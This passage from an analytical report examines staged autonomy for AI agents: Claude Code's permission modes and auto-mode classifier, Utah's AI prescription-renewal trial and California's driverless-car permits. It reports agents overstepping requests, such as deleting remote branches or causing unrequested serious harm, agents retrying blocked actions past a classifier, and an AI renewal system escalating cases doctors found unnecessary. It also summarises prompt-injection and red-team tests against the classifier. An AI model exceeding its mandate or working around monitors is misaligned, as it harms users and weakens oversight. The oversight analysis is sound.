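| Don't ask | Only what the user approved in advance; it refuses the rest | Automated scripts |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | Isolated machines |

A user can change modes during a session with a keystroke, without providing any evidence to justify the change. But an employer can turn auto mode off for its staff, and a rule forbidding a particular tool or command applies in every mode. A project's own settings file can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, which prevents code downloaded from someone else from raising the agent's autonomy on a developer's machine.

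Auto mode is hard to place on Feng and colleagues' scale because they allow the "user" to be another AI agent. It is level 4 if the approving model counts as the user, but close to level 5 if only a person does.

### Approval by habit

In manual mode, the developer nominally approves every action that changes anything before Claude Code takes it. When Anthropic launched auto mode, it called manual approval a safe default but said it stops a developer from starting a large task and walking away (*Auto mode for Claude Code*). However, manual approval is safe only if the developer reads the prompts.

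In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither figure measures how careful users are. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a user who refuses only the dangerous ones will approve 99.9%, almost the same as the 100% approved by a user who never reads anything. Real users refuse more than either, but they may be refusing commands that are just useless or wrong, not dangerous.

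Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, which suggests that they read them. But people can reject a plan for many reasons unrelated to safety, so comparing plans with permission prompts doesn't prove that users ignore the prompts.

Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how often people refuse dangerous requests. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a coding environment built for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused the command 13.6% of the time (143 of 1,053).

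Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, because testers approved most of these commands even early on. Some of the decline may also arise because people who click quickly see more prompts, so they make up more of the later responses. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so a developer working on a live database may refuse more.

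Outside the experiment, 62% of users had, as of June, either used bypass mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Prompts would stop about 10% of dangerous actions overall (0.75 × 13.6%) if all the other sessions used prompts, people caught 13.6% of the dangerous requests in them, and dangerous actions were equally common in sessions with and without prompts.

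### More automatic approval, more interruptions

Approving each action is only one way to supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people supervise agents in real use. It drew on millions of interactions, including samples of 500,000 Claude Code sessions and almost a million tool calls by customers' own agents. Claude usually made the judgements the study needed, such as how complex a task was, because privacy limits kept the researchers from reading the underlying data.

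Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Interruptions also became more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops or someone stops it.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together as a change in method, with experienced users watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong instead of approving each step. Considered alone, automatic approval could also mean that people become careless as they get used to the agent.

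A third possibility is that interruptions replace refusals, since someone who has turned off prompts can no longer say no to one. A rough calculation suggests this can't be the whole explanation. The overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9% of turns as automatic approval goes from 20% to 40% of sessions. If interruption rates depended only on the setting, and sessions had similar numbers of turns, users would have to interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval and only 1% without it. A gap that large is unlikely, so experienced users probably interrupt more within at least one setting. They may be more watchful, or they may be giving the agent harder tasks, which the study could not rule out.

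Users mostly interrupted to steer the work, which makes the trend weaker evidence of safety. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic could test its interpretation more directly by reporting how often users stop a harmful action in sessions with automatic approval.

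Even a watchful user can be too slow to stop a harmful action. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but an agent can delete a folder in less than a second. Users would also have to watch closely for a long time during the longest 0.1% of turns, which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026.

The agent also limits itself by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. These questions are useful, but they depend on the agent's own judgement, so they aren't a control in the sense used here. Auto mode also weakens this limit because, according to Anthropic, it encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarification.

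Anthropic concluded from the study that regulators should ask whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene, rather than require them to approve every action. The tester experiment supports the advice against requiring approval for every action. The ability to monitor and intervene needs its own measure, because a user who could step in but isn't watching gives no more protection than one who approves by habit.

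### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, released in March 2026, replaces the person answering permission prompts with a classifier. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, go ahead immediately. Most edits inside the project folder do too, because developers can review them in version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

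The classifier works in two stages. A quick filter makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, the same model reasons through the case before making a final decision. The agent receives the reason for a block and tries to find a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user for permission.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't influence the classifier toward a bad decision. Removing the tool results protects the classifier from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, but it also removes useful context. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier has no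 way to determine whether the agent looked up the job number or made it up.

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly to stop agents from going too far when they try to help. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own machine. Auto mode is supposed to block such an action unless the user specifically asks for it.

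### A miss rate from 52 cases

Anthropic published these error rates with the launch. A false positive is a harmless action that the classifier blocks, and a false negative is a dangerous one that it allows.

| Test set | Number of actions | Error measured | Quick filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions by employees' agents | 10,000 | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond the user's request | 52 | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
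| Invented attempts to leak data | 1,000 | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The classifier's 17% miss rate is the most important figure, but it comes from the smallest sample. It corresponds to 9 misses in 52 dangerous actions (17.3%). The exact 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 30%, so the classifier could be missing anywhere from one dangerous action in 12 to nearly one in three. The quick filter's 6.6% doesn't match any whole number of cases out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%), so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Averaging would reduce the noise from the classifier's own randomness, but the sample would still contain only 52 actions.

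The way Anthropic found the 52 actions could also make the classifier look better than it is. Each action is in the set because an employee refused it or someone flagged it later. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's history. By November, users who wanted to lift a block had to name the action and the detail that made it dangerous, such as the branch the agent would overwrite. Anthropic has not published a new miss rate for the original kind of test.

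The second stage also lets through some dangerous actions that the first would have blocked. If an agent attempts 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous, the quick filter alone would stop about 93 of the dangerous ones and block almost 8,500 harmless ones. Both stages together would stop 83 and block about 400 harmless ones. Anthropic in effect accepts ten more dangerous actions to avoid about 8,100 needless blocks. This is reasonable for everyday coding, where a false alarm leads to a retry, but someone working on a hospital's database might prefer the quick filter alone.

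### An attentive reviewer, a tired one and none

Anthropic also ran auto mode on the dangerous commands from the tester experiment.

| Reviewer | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|
| None (bypass mode) | Practically none |
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | About 5% |
| Testers early in a session | About 17% |
| Auto mode, 52 real cases, March | 83% |
| Auto mode, the testers' commands, August | 89% |
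| An attentive person | No measurement |

Auto mode is clearly better than no review, and better than the testers at any point in a session. Adding the testers to auto mode would have helped little. They caught 6 of the 116 commands it missed (5%), but would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the classifier's. The testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, which reduces the protection a second reviewer adds.

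It is still unclear how auto mode compares with an attentive person. The 52 real cases can't settle this, since some are in the sample because an employee refused them, which makes the human success rate on those cases 100% by construction. In March, Anthropic conceded that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

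Reading the prompt carefully may not be enough either. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another with a different configuration it deletes the source code. The command looks the same in both, so a reviewer would have to inspect the configuration to know what it will delete.

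The paper's alternative, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and shows a separate AI model what changed. If that model objects, Caper restores the earlier state. In 102 tasks where a tool secretly destroyed a file, harm occurred in 7.8% of cases with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of matching tasks in which the tool was harmless. One of the six systems was auto mode running with another company's models, so its result reflects auto mode's design, not the product's actual error rate. Caper can't take back an email or a public post, so it has to run commands in an environment cut off from the network.

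### Tests by outsiders

In April, the first independent test found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic's 17%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) used 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but left the target, reach or risk vague. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions that followed (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). The researchers don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figure, because they deliberately made their tasks ambiguous.

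Much of the problem was coverage, because the classifier didn't check edits inside the project folder, which made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. It caught 29.7% of the dangerous actions it checked, but auto mode as a whole stopped only 19.0% of all dangerous actions. This implies that the classifier checked about 64% of them (19.0 / 29.7), so even a perfect classifier would have missed more than a third. The gap was widest in a clean-up task where the usual command-line tool wasn't available and agents achieved the same effect by editing files.

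The classifier also blocked 31.9% of the harmless actions it evaluated, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's test on real traffic. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a Claude model labelled the actions as safe or dangerous and people checked the labels. Some of those labels must have been debatable because the requests were so vague.

Anthropic has since commissioned its own tests. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted invented attacks into real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones, along with advice. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. OpenAI did not report taking this precaution in its July replay. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old one had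 missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three latest Claude models in auto mode. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4% by the rule of three. But runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results, and if each scenario counted as only one independent case, the bound would be about 4%.

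The test also provides little evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09% of attacks on the same models succeeded in bypass mode. If each of the three models faced 720 attempts, about two attacks succeeded in total, so auto mode had almost nothing to prevent. Automatic review made a much larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, where it reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%.

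A fixed set of attacks can't represent an attacker who adapts to the product. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that in August the security researcher Rehberger broke through auto mode in three or four out of five runs with each of three attack set-ups. The samples are tiny, but they show that the risk isn't zero. The developer Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that automatic review is better than endless prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

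### A new default, and a lower standard to beat

On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. By November it was the default for interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan, with some exceptions, such as organisations using the configuration for US health-privacy law. Users can still switch back, but many people keep the default, so Anthropic now chooses the mode for them.

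The company had set out to test whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. This is a gate criterion of sorts, but it only compares the new control with the old one and sets no limit on acceptable harm. It is also easier to meet when people are worse at answering prompts.

In the tester experiment, auto mode let through 11% of dangerous commands and the testers let through 86%. An agent in auto mode would therefore have to attempt about eight times as many dangerous actions to do as much damage as one supervised by the testers. That margin matters because removing the prompts lets agents do more work. Among the business customers that adopted auto mode, its users completed about 25% more proposed code changes. On Ji and colleagues' deliberately vague tasks, auto mode let through 81% of dangerous actions. Nobody has tested people on those tasks, so it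 is unknown whether auto mode does better than they would.

Anthropic's evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Anthropic selected sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged and whose owners allowed the use of their data, then had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

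The flagging could also distort the comparison. If the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, the overall rates of serious harm found this way would be 0.063% and 0.072%, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic would need to publish both flagging rates to rule this out.

Some later changes rely less on the classifier's judgement. Anthropic now uses a separate rule for the most destructive deletions, such as erasing a user's entire home folder. If the server running a check returns no verdict, Claude Code refuses the action. Users can also write a fixed rule against an action. This is safer than forbidding it in conversation, because the classifier may no longer receive an instruction after the software condenses a long session.

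Another change weakened a withdrawal rule. At launch, an unattended session ended after three blocks in a row or 20 in total, because nobody was there to answer a prompt. By November, Claude Code still refused the blocked action but let the agent continue. This gives an agent as persistent as OpenAI's long-running model more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier while no one is watching.

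## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement that lets Doctronic, a New York startup, use an AI system to renew prescriptions. At first, doctors approve every renewal. Later they would review renewals after the pharmacy has received them, and eventually they would review only a sample. The agreement ties the move away from prior approval to the number of patients the system has handled, whereas Anthropic made that move for Claude Code after comparing error rates.

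### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. It is titled a draft, but the parties signed it in October 2025. The system may renew a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply of a drug that a licensed clinician has already prescribed. It may not start a new drug or change a dose, and patients must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals.

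The list contains about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), it leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is loose, since the list includes metformin, a diabetes drug for which the memorandum notes that kidney tests matter.

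Patients prove their identity and photograph the old label or bottle. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacies' dispensing records, then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in health. If it finds no problem, it recommends renewal. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it sends the request to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a doctor.

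Dispensing records show which drugs a patient collected and little else. They can miss recent blood tests, a new pregnancy, or a hospital's decision to stop a drug whose prescription is still active. The system can ask about these things, but the patient may not know or may not mention them. A better model would not fix this, because it would still lack the information.

### Who is liable

A 2024 law allows Utah to suspend some of its rules so that companies can test AI products. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office needs the agreement of the agency that regulates the industry, which in this trial is the Division of Professional Licensing. The division agreed not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when the AI authorises renewals. It also agreed not to discipline clinicians simply because their names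 appear on those prescriptions, provided they have no direct contact with the patient.

Federal law still applies, but the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the Food and Drug Administration had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

Under the agreement, patients can still sue Doctronic, and the company must cover claims against the state that arise from the company's work. Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* says the programme carries malpractice insurance. But until at least May, the company's terms of service said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, the office's later slide deck for the medical board, lists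 changes to the terms that "clarify liability".

### Two versions of the 250

When the trial began, Fortune (2026) reported that doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each medication category before the AI could act alone. Citing Politico, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) described this count by drug class as Doctronic's own requirement. The signed agreement instead counts the first 250 patients across all drugs.

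| Stage | Patients | Review by doctors under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with a quarterly analysis of escalated cases |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second stage, in which the company would sample 10% of cases. The AI office's director can amend the review plan in writing after consulting the licensing division, so the numbers could change without a new agreement.

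The agreement sets no error rate that would keep the trial from advancing or return it to an earlier stage. It names several measures for the first stage, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no required value for any of them. Read literally, the agreement ends the first stage after 250 patients, however badly the system performs. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) later added the condition that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before the second stage, but did not define the phrase.

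State officials make the decision, and the medical board only advises. The AI office can modify or cancel the trial at any time, and Doctronic must send the office monthly reports and notify it of any complaints or harm it learns of. The agreement ends if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations and can't offer an adequate plan to fix the problem. No rule specifies what would return the system from sampling to prior approval, so officials would have to decide that after something had gone wrong.

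### What 250 clean renewals would show

If 250 renewals had no errors, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate, the same as for the shop's 250 error-free refunds. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a 1.2% error rate, 20,000 renewals would include 240 errors.

The evidence is weaker still if the count is of patients and each makes one request. The system has recommended renewal in 72% of cases, so 250 patients would produce about 180 recommendations, and the bound would rise to 1.7%. Patients who return for a second drug would add more renewals, but these wouldn't be fully independent of the first.

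A count this small can easily miss rare drug interactions. A dangerous interaction that affects one renewal in 1,000 has a 78% chance of not occurring in the first 250, but would occur about 20 times in 20,000. Doctors might also not recognise it when it occurs, particularly if the patient forgets to mention one of the drugs.

Later patients may also differ from the first 250. The AI office acknowledges an unknown self-selection bias among the service's users. Once renewals no longer need a doctor's approval, the system may attract people whose own doctor has refused to renew a drug, and they may be at greater risk than the early users.

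The agreement also doesn't restart the count when the model changes, even though Doctronic plans to update the system regularly and feed clinical outcomes back into its training. One likely change would be to make the system less cautious. Doctors judged 31% of its escalations unnecessary, and Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. If the system approved all of those cases, it would recommend renewal for about 81% of requests, up from 72%. About one in nine of those recommendations would then be for the kind of case that the earlier version escalated as too uncertain. The state, however, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

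### Why drug classes matter

A single total across all drugs can include little evidence about an uncommon class. If blood thinners account for 2% of renewals, the first 250 will contain about five, and five clean renewals can't rule out an error rate of 45%. Requiring 250 clean renewals in each class would lower that upper bound to 1.2% for blood thinners, but it would take about 12,500 renewals overall. Until then, under this coverage by category of task, doctors would keep approving blood thinner renewals while the system renewed more common drugs alone.

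Classes can still be too broad. The agreement's list puts flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, in the same cardiovascular class as common cholesterol and blood pressure tablets. The system could therefore pass for the whole class without ever renewing flecainide. In May the AI office proposed removing flecainide from the trial.

Counting by class also misses combinations of drugs. A list of 190 drugs has almost 18,000 possible pairs, and many of the risky ones involve different classes. For example, ibuprofen can make bleeding more likely in someone taking the blood thinner apixaban. If a patient renewed both, each renewal could be correct on its own and would count as a success in its class unless somebody checked the two drugs together.

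An equal count for each class also does not account for the severity of errors. A 1.2% error rate may be acceptable for vitamin D, but not for a drug that can cause a fatal bleed. In May, the AI office proposed stricter rules for three drugs that prevent clots: questions about bleeding before every renewal, an initial supply of 30 days, a doctor's visit at about 90 days and current laboratory results. These checks are based on how the drugs can cause harm, so they are more useful than a larger count alone.

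### Agreement with doctors

Doctronic supported its application with a study of 500 urgent-care video consultations. Its AI and the doctors chose the same main diagnosis in 81% of cases, and their treatment plans matched in 99.2%. The company's two co-founders, Matt Pavelle and Oskowitz, co-wrote the study. It also tested a different task from renewal, since urgent care mostly concerns new complaints, while a renewal requires deciding whether a long-term treatment is still suitable.

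The treatment measure was also lenient. The diagnoses differed in 95 cases, but the treatment plans differed in only four, so in at least 91 cases the AI and the doctor disagreed about the illness but their treatments counted as matching. That may be reasonable when two mild infections need the same care, but it makes the 99.2% treatment agreement weak evidence that the system detects when a drug has become unsafe.

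The trial's own results, published in May, are more relevant. They cover the first five months and give percentages without the number of cases. Scaled to 1,000 requests, and assuming that doctors would have renewed whenever they called the AI overcautious, they look like this:

| AI's decision | Doctor would renew | Doctor wanted more information or agreed with escalation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
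| Recommend renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| Escalate to a doctor | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

Doctors agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations (655 of 720). The AI's recall on the cases that most needed a doctor matters more for safety, and it was much lower. Doctors saw a reason not to renew immediately in 258 cases, and the AI had escalated 193 of them (75%).

A second doctor reviewed the disputed recommendations and usually agreed with the AI. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it raises agreement to 97% and recall to about 90%. But the second review could only improve the score, because it covered only recommendations that the first doctor had questioned. If both doctors had been required to approve, agreement would have been at most 91%.

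All the doctors in these results worked with Doctronic, and they judged each case from information the AI had gathered. If the AI didn't ask about a symptom, the doctor might not know to ask, and the case would still count as agreement. Doctors may also start approving by habit, as the testers of Claude Code did. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which could test this by giving doctors the same patients without the AI's recommendation.

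According to the state's slides, doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with each other. This suggests the AI's judgements are similar to doctors', but agreement is too crude a measure for the gate. If two doctors disagree on several renewals in every 100, their rate of disagreement with the AI can't reveal an AI error rate of 1%. Measuring safety requires following patients after renewal, recording bleeding, hospital visits and missed treatment, and comparing the results with those of similar patients who renewed in the usual way.

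### The doctors' objections and the case for access

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision, and that patients who keep renewing without one may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

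Daniel Aaron, a doctor and legal scholar, told Straight Arrow News (*Paging Dr. Algorithm*) that patients may mention a headache or rash at a renewal visit, and a clinician can judge whether the drug caused it. Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the system can't. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned that using such systems without doctors' input would pose serious risks.

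The state refused to suspend the trial because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That reason was good for the first stage, but the board was objecting to a system that would eventually act without that review. The consumer group Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) raises the same objection to designs in which human review "becomes episodic rather than continuous".

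The AI office's May memorandum has a similar weakness. It recommends encouraging, but not requiring, patients to share their health records or accept a free video appointment. One reason it gives is that doctors already review every renewal in the first stage, but the records would matter most after that review ends.

The memorandum's stronger argument is that requiring Doctronic to have full records would hold it to a standard that some existing services don't meet. Doctors who cover for colleagues often approve renewals after a brief look, and Utah's pharmacists may issue emergency refills without contacting the prescriber. But the memorandum also accepts that pharmacists and emergency doctors see the patient in person, and that records are most useful for the long-term conditions covered by the trial.

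Making renewals difficult also harms patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and waits for a new appointment can last weeks or months. It also cites research associating missed medication with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Pavelle attributes roughly 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, including their cost. The trial addresses only part of that, since an easier renewal doesn't help someone who can't afford the drug.

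Whether the benefits outweigh the risks therefore depends on who uses the service. A patient who is about to run out of blood pressure tablets and has no appointment for two months may be much safer using a system with a small error rate than going without the tablets. A patient who could easily see their own doctor gains convenience but may lose a useful check. Doctronic could show which group it mostly serves by asking patients what they would have done without the service.

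### Still in the first stage

Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported in October that doctors still had to approve every renewal. The agreement's initial 12-month term ended that month and could be extended once, by up to a year. The trial therefore seems to have spent almost all of its first term in stage 1. The published results don't show whether this was because it had not reached 250 patients or because officials kept prior approval in place for longer than the agreement required.

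They contain no data on patients' health after renewal, and neither the state nor Doctronic appears to have published any since. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, and that the office had no robust evidence of benefits. It also said an outside security test had found potential vulnerabilities under deliberate misuse, though the office thought the safeguards substantially limited the risk to typical users.

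Without active follow-up, the absence of reported incidents is weak evidence that the renewals are safe. A patient who is bleeding will go to a hospital, which may not know that an AI system recommended the renewal.

Utah has since set a clearer gate for another company. In October it allowed Nolla Health's app to prescribe eight topical acne treatments. Nolla can advance only if its prescriptions match doctors' decisions at least 95% of the time and it misses no "hard stops", cases where the patient must not receive the drug, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors review prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400. Nolla also met the medical board before approval, and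 a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

Utah thus set explicit pass marks for acne creams but not for renewals of blood thinners. Even meeting Nolla's stricter condition would be weak evidence if few hard stops occur. If only ten of the first 100 patients have one and the app catches all ten, the upper bound on its miss rate would still be 26%. The state could solve this by ending the first stage after a set number of hard stops rather than a set number of patients.

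## California's permits for driverless cars

California has regulated self-driving cars on public roads since 2014 and grants them autonomy in stages. A company first tests with a driver at the wheel, then without one, and only then offers the vehicle to the public. As in Utah's trial, a company needs a set amount of experience to move up, which California counts in miles. But the state must also be satisfied that the vehicle is safe, and it can legally take permission back, as it has done.

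### Three permits and a second regulator

The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits. When it first allowed driverless testing and public use in 2018, it relied heavily on the companies' own judgement. According to CalChamber Alert's *State OKs Driverless Testing, Public Use Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), a manufacturer had to certify that it had tested its vehicle and was satisfied that the vehicle was safe.

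California's DMV adopted stricter rules on 28 April 2026, after three rounds of public comment. The table lists the main conditions for ordinary cars, from its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* and *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

| Permit | Who supervises | Evidence the company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver in the driver's seat | Tests under controlled conditions that resemble the intended roads; a safety case |
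| Driverless testing | Remote staff | 50,000 autonomous miles with a test driver; records of system failures, crashes and hard braking; a safety case |
| Deployment of driverless cars | Remote staff | 50,000 autonomous miles without a driver; records of crashes, hard braking and stranded vehicles; a safety case |

Members of the public may ride in a test vehicle, but the company can't charge them. The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself, but a robotaxi company also needs permission to carry paying passengers from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that the DMV's new rules leave the Commission's requirements unchanged.

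Each permit covers a stated operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the system is designed to work. A company that wants to enter a new area, use a new type of road, raise the top speed by more than 15 mph or add a new model must apply again, normally after another 25,000 test miles. The company must give each test vehicle's software version when it applies, but a later software update does not require it to apply again or repeat the miles. One version's record can therefore support the use of another, as with Doctronic's renewals.

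The safety case is the main addition to the 2018 approach. In it, the company must argue that its engineering has removed any unreasonable risk of accident, injury or death, and must cover topics such as testing, cybersecurity, remote assistance and the car's behaviour after a crash. The DMV may consult outside experts, but it receives a "comprehensive description" of the case, and companies can redact confidential information from the version the public can request. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to judge why the DMV gave a particular approval.

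### Counting disengagements

For about a decade, the best-known public measure of progress was disengagements, in which a safety driver takes over from the car. Companies had to report them every year. Under the old rule, a takeover counted if the technology had failed or if the driver had needed to step in for safety, and the company judged whether that need existed.

Apple's filing for 2018 shows how much the definition of a disengagement could affect the reported rate. Over the whole year, Apple reported about 69,500 disengagements in 79,700 miles, or one every 1.1 miles. In July, however, it began counting only "important" disengagements, those that might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. On that basis it reported 28 in about 56,000 miles, or one every 2,000 miles. The cars may also have improved, but a difference this large must come mostly from the change in definition.

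Choosing easier routes also improves the figure. Suppose a car needs help once every 500 miles downtown and once every 20,000 miles in quiet suburbs. If it drives 50,000 miles in each, it will have about 102 disengagements, or one every 980 miles. If the same car drives 10,000 miles downtown and 90,000 in the suburbs, it will have about 24, or one every 4,100 miles, which is about four times better. A company could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would lower the count but make the tests more dangerous.

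Hawkins's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports* described the reports as a reminder of how little there was to measure the success of these vehicles. The California DMV never designed them for comparing companies, according to its *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The reports also left out cars operating under deployment permits, so they covered less of a company's driving as the company gained more autonomy.

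The 2026 rules replace disengagement reporting with several narrower measures. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* records that commenters supported having companies report system failures instead. The table shows what companies must report during testing, mostly every month, and what each measure can miss.

| Measure | What counts | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
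| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents reliable driving | Poor decisions that the company doesn't class as malfunctions |
| Immobilisations | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, and a person has to drive or retrieve it | Stops after which the car continues by itself |
| Hard braking | The car brakes at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 m/s (about 7 mph) | Anything on roads with a limit below 35 mph |
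| Crashes | Any crash covered by a federal reporting order | Minor crashes below the federal threshold |
| Mileage | Autonomous miles driven by each vehicle | How difficult those miles were |

The hard-braking measure leaves the least room for judgement, because the car's own sensors can show whether an event meets the definition. But many city streets, where cars meet the most pedestrians, have limits of 25 or 30 mph. A car that stays on such streets could have a perfect record on this measure even if it often brakes sharply for people who aren't there.

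The system-failure measure requires companies to report every system failure in which the driver took over, whatever a simulation predicts. Previously, some companies simulated what would have happened without the takeover and used the result to decide whether to count the disengagement. Companies still decide what counts as a malfunction. If a car misjudges a cyclist's path while all its parts work normally, a company could call that a weakness in the car's driving rather than a malfunction, and not report it.

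### How many miles are enough

A company could reach 50,000 miles in 50 days with ten cars each driving 100 miles a day. California's test vehicles covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025. The rules set no maximum number of crashes or failures in the 50,000 miles, so, like Utah's 250-patient requirement, the mileage requirement only sets how much evidence a company must collect. The DMV can still refuse a permit if the results are bad.

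In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to prove its safety by mileage alone. The US road death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph.

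More common events need fewer miles.

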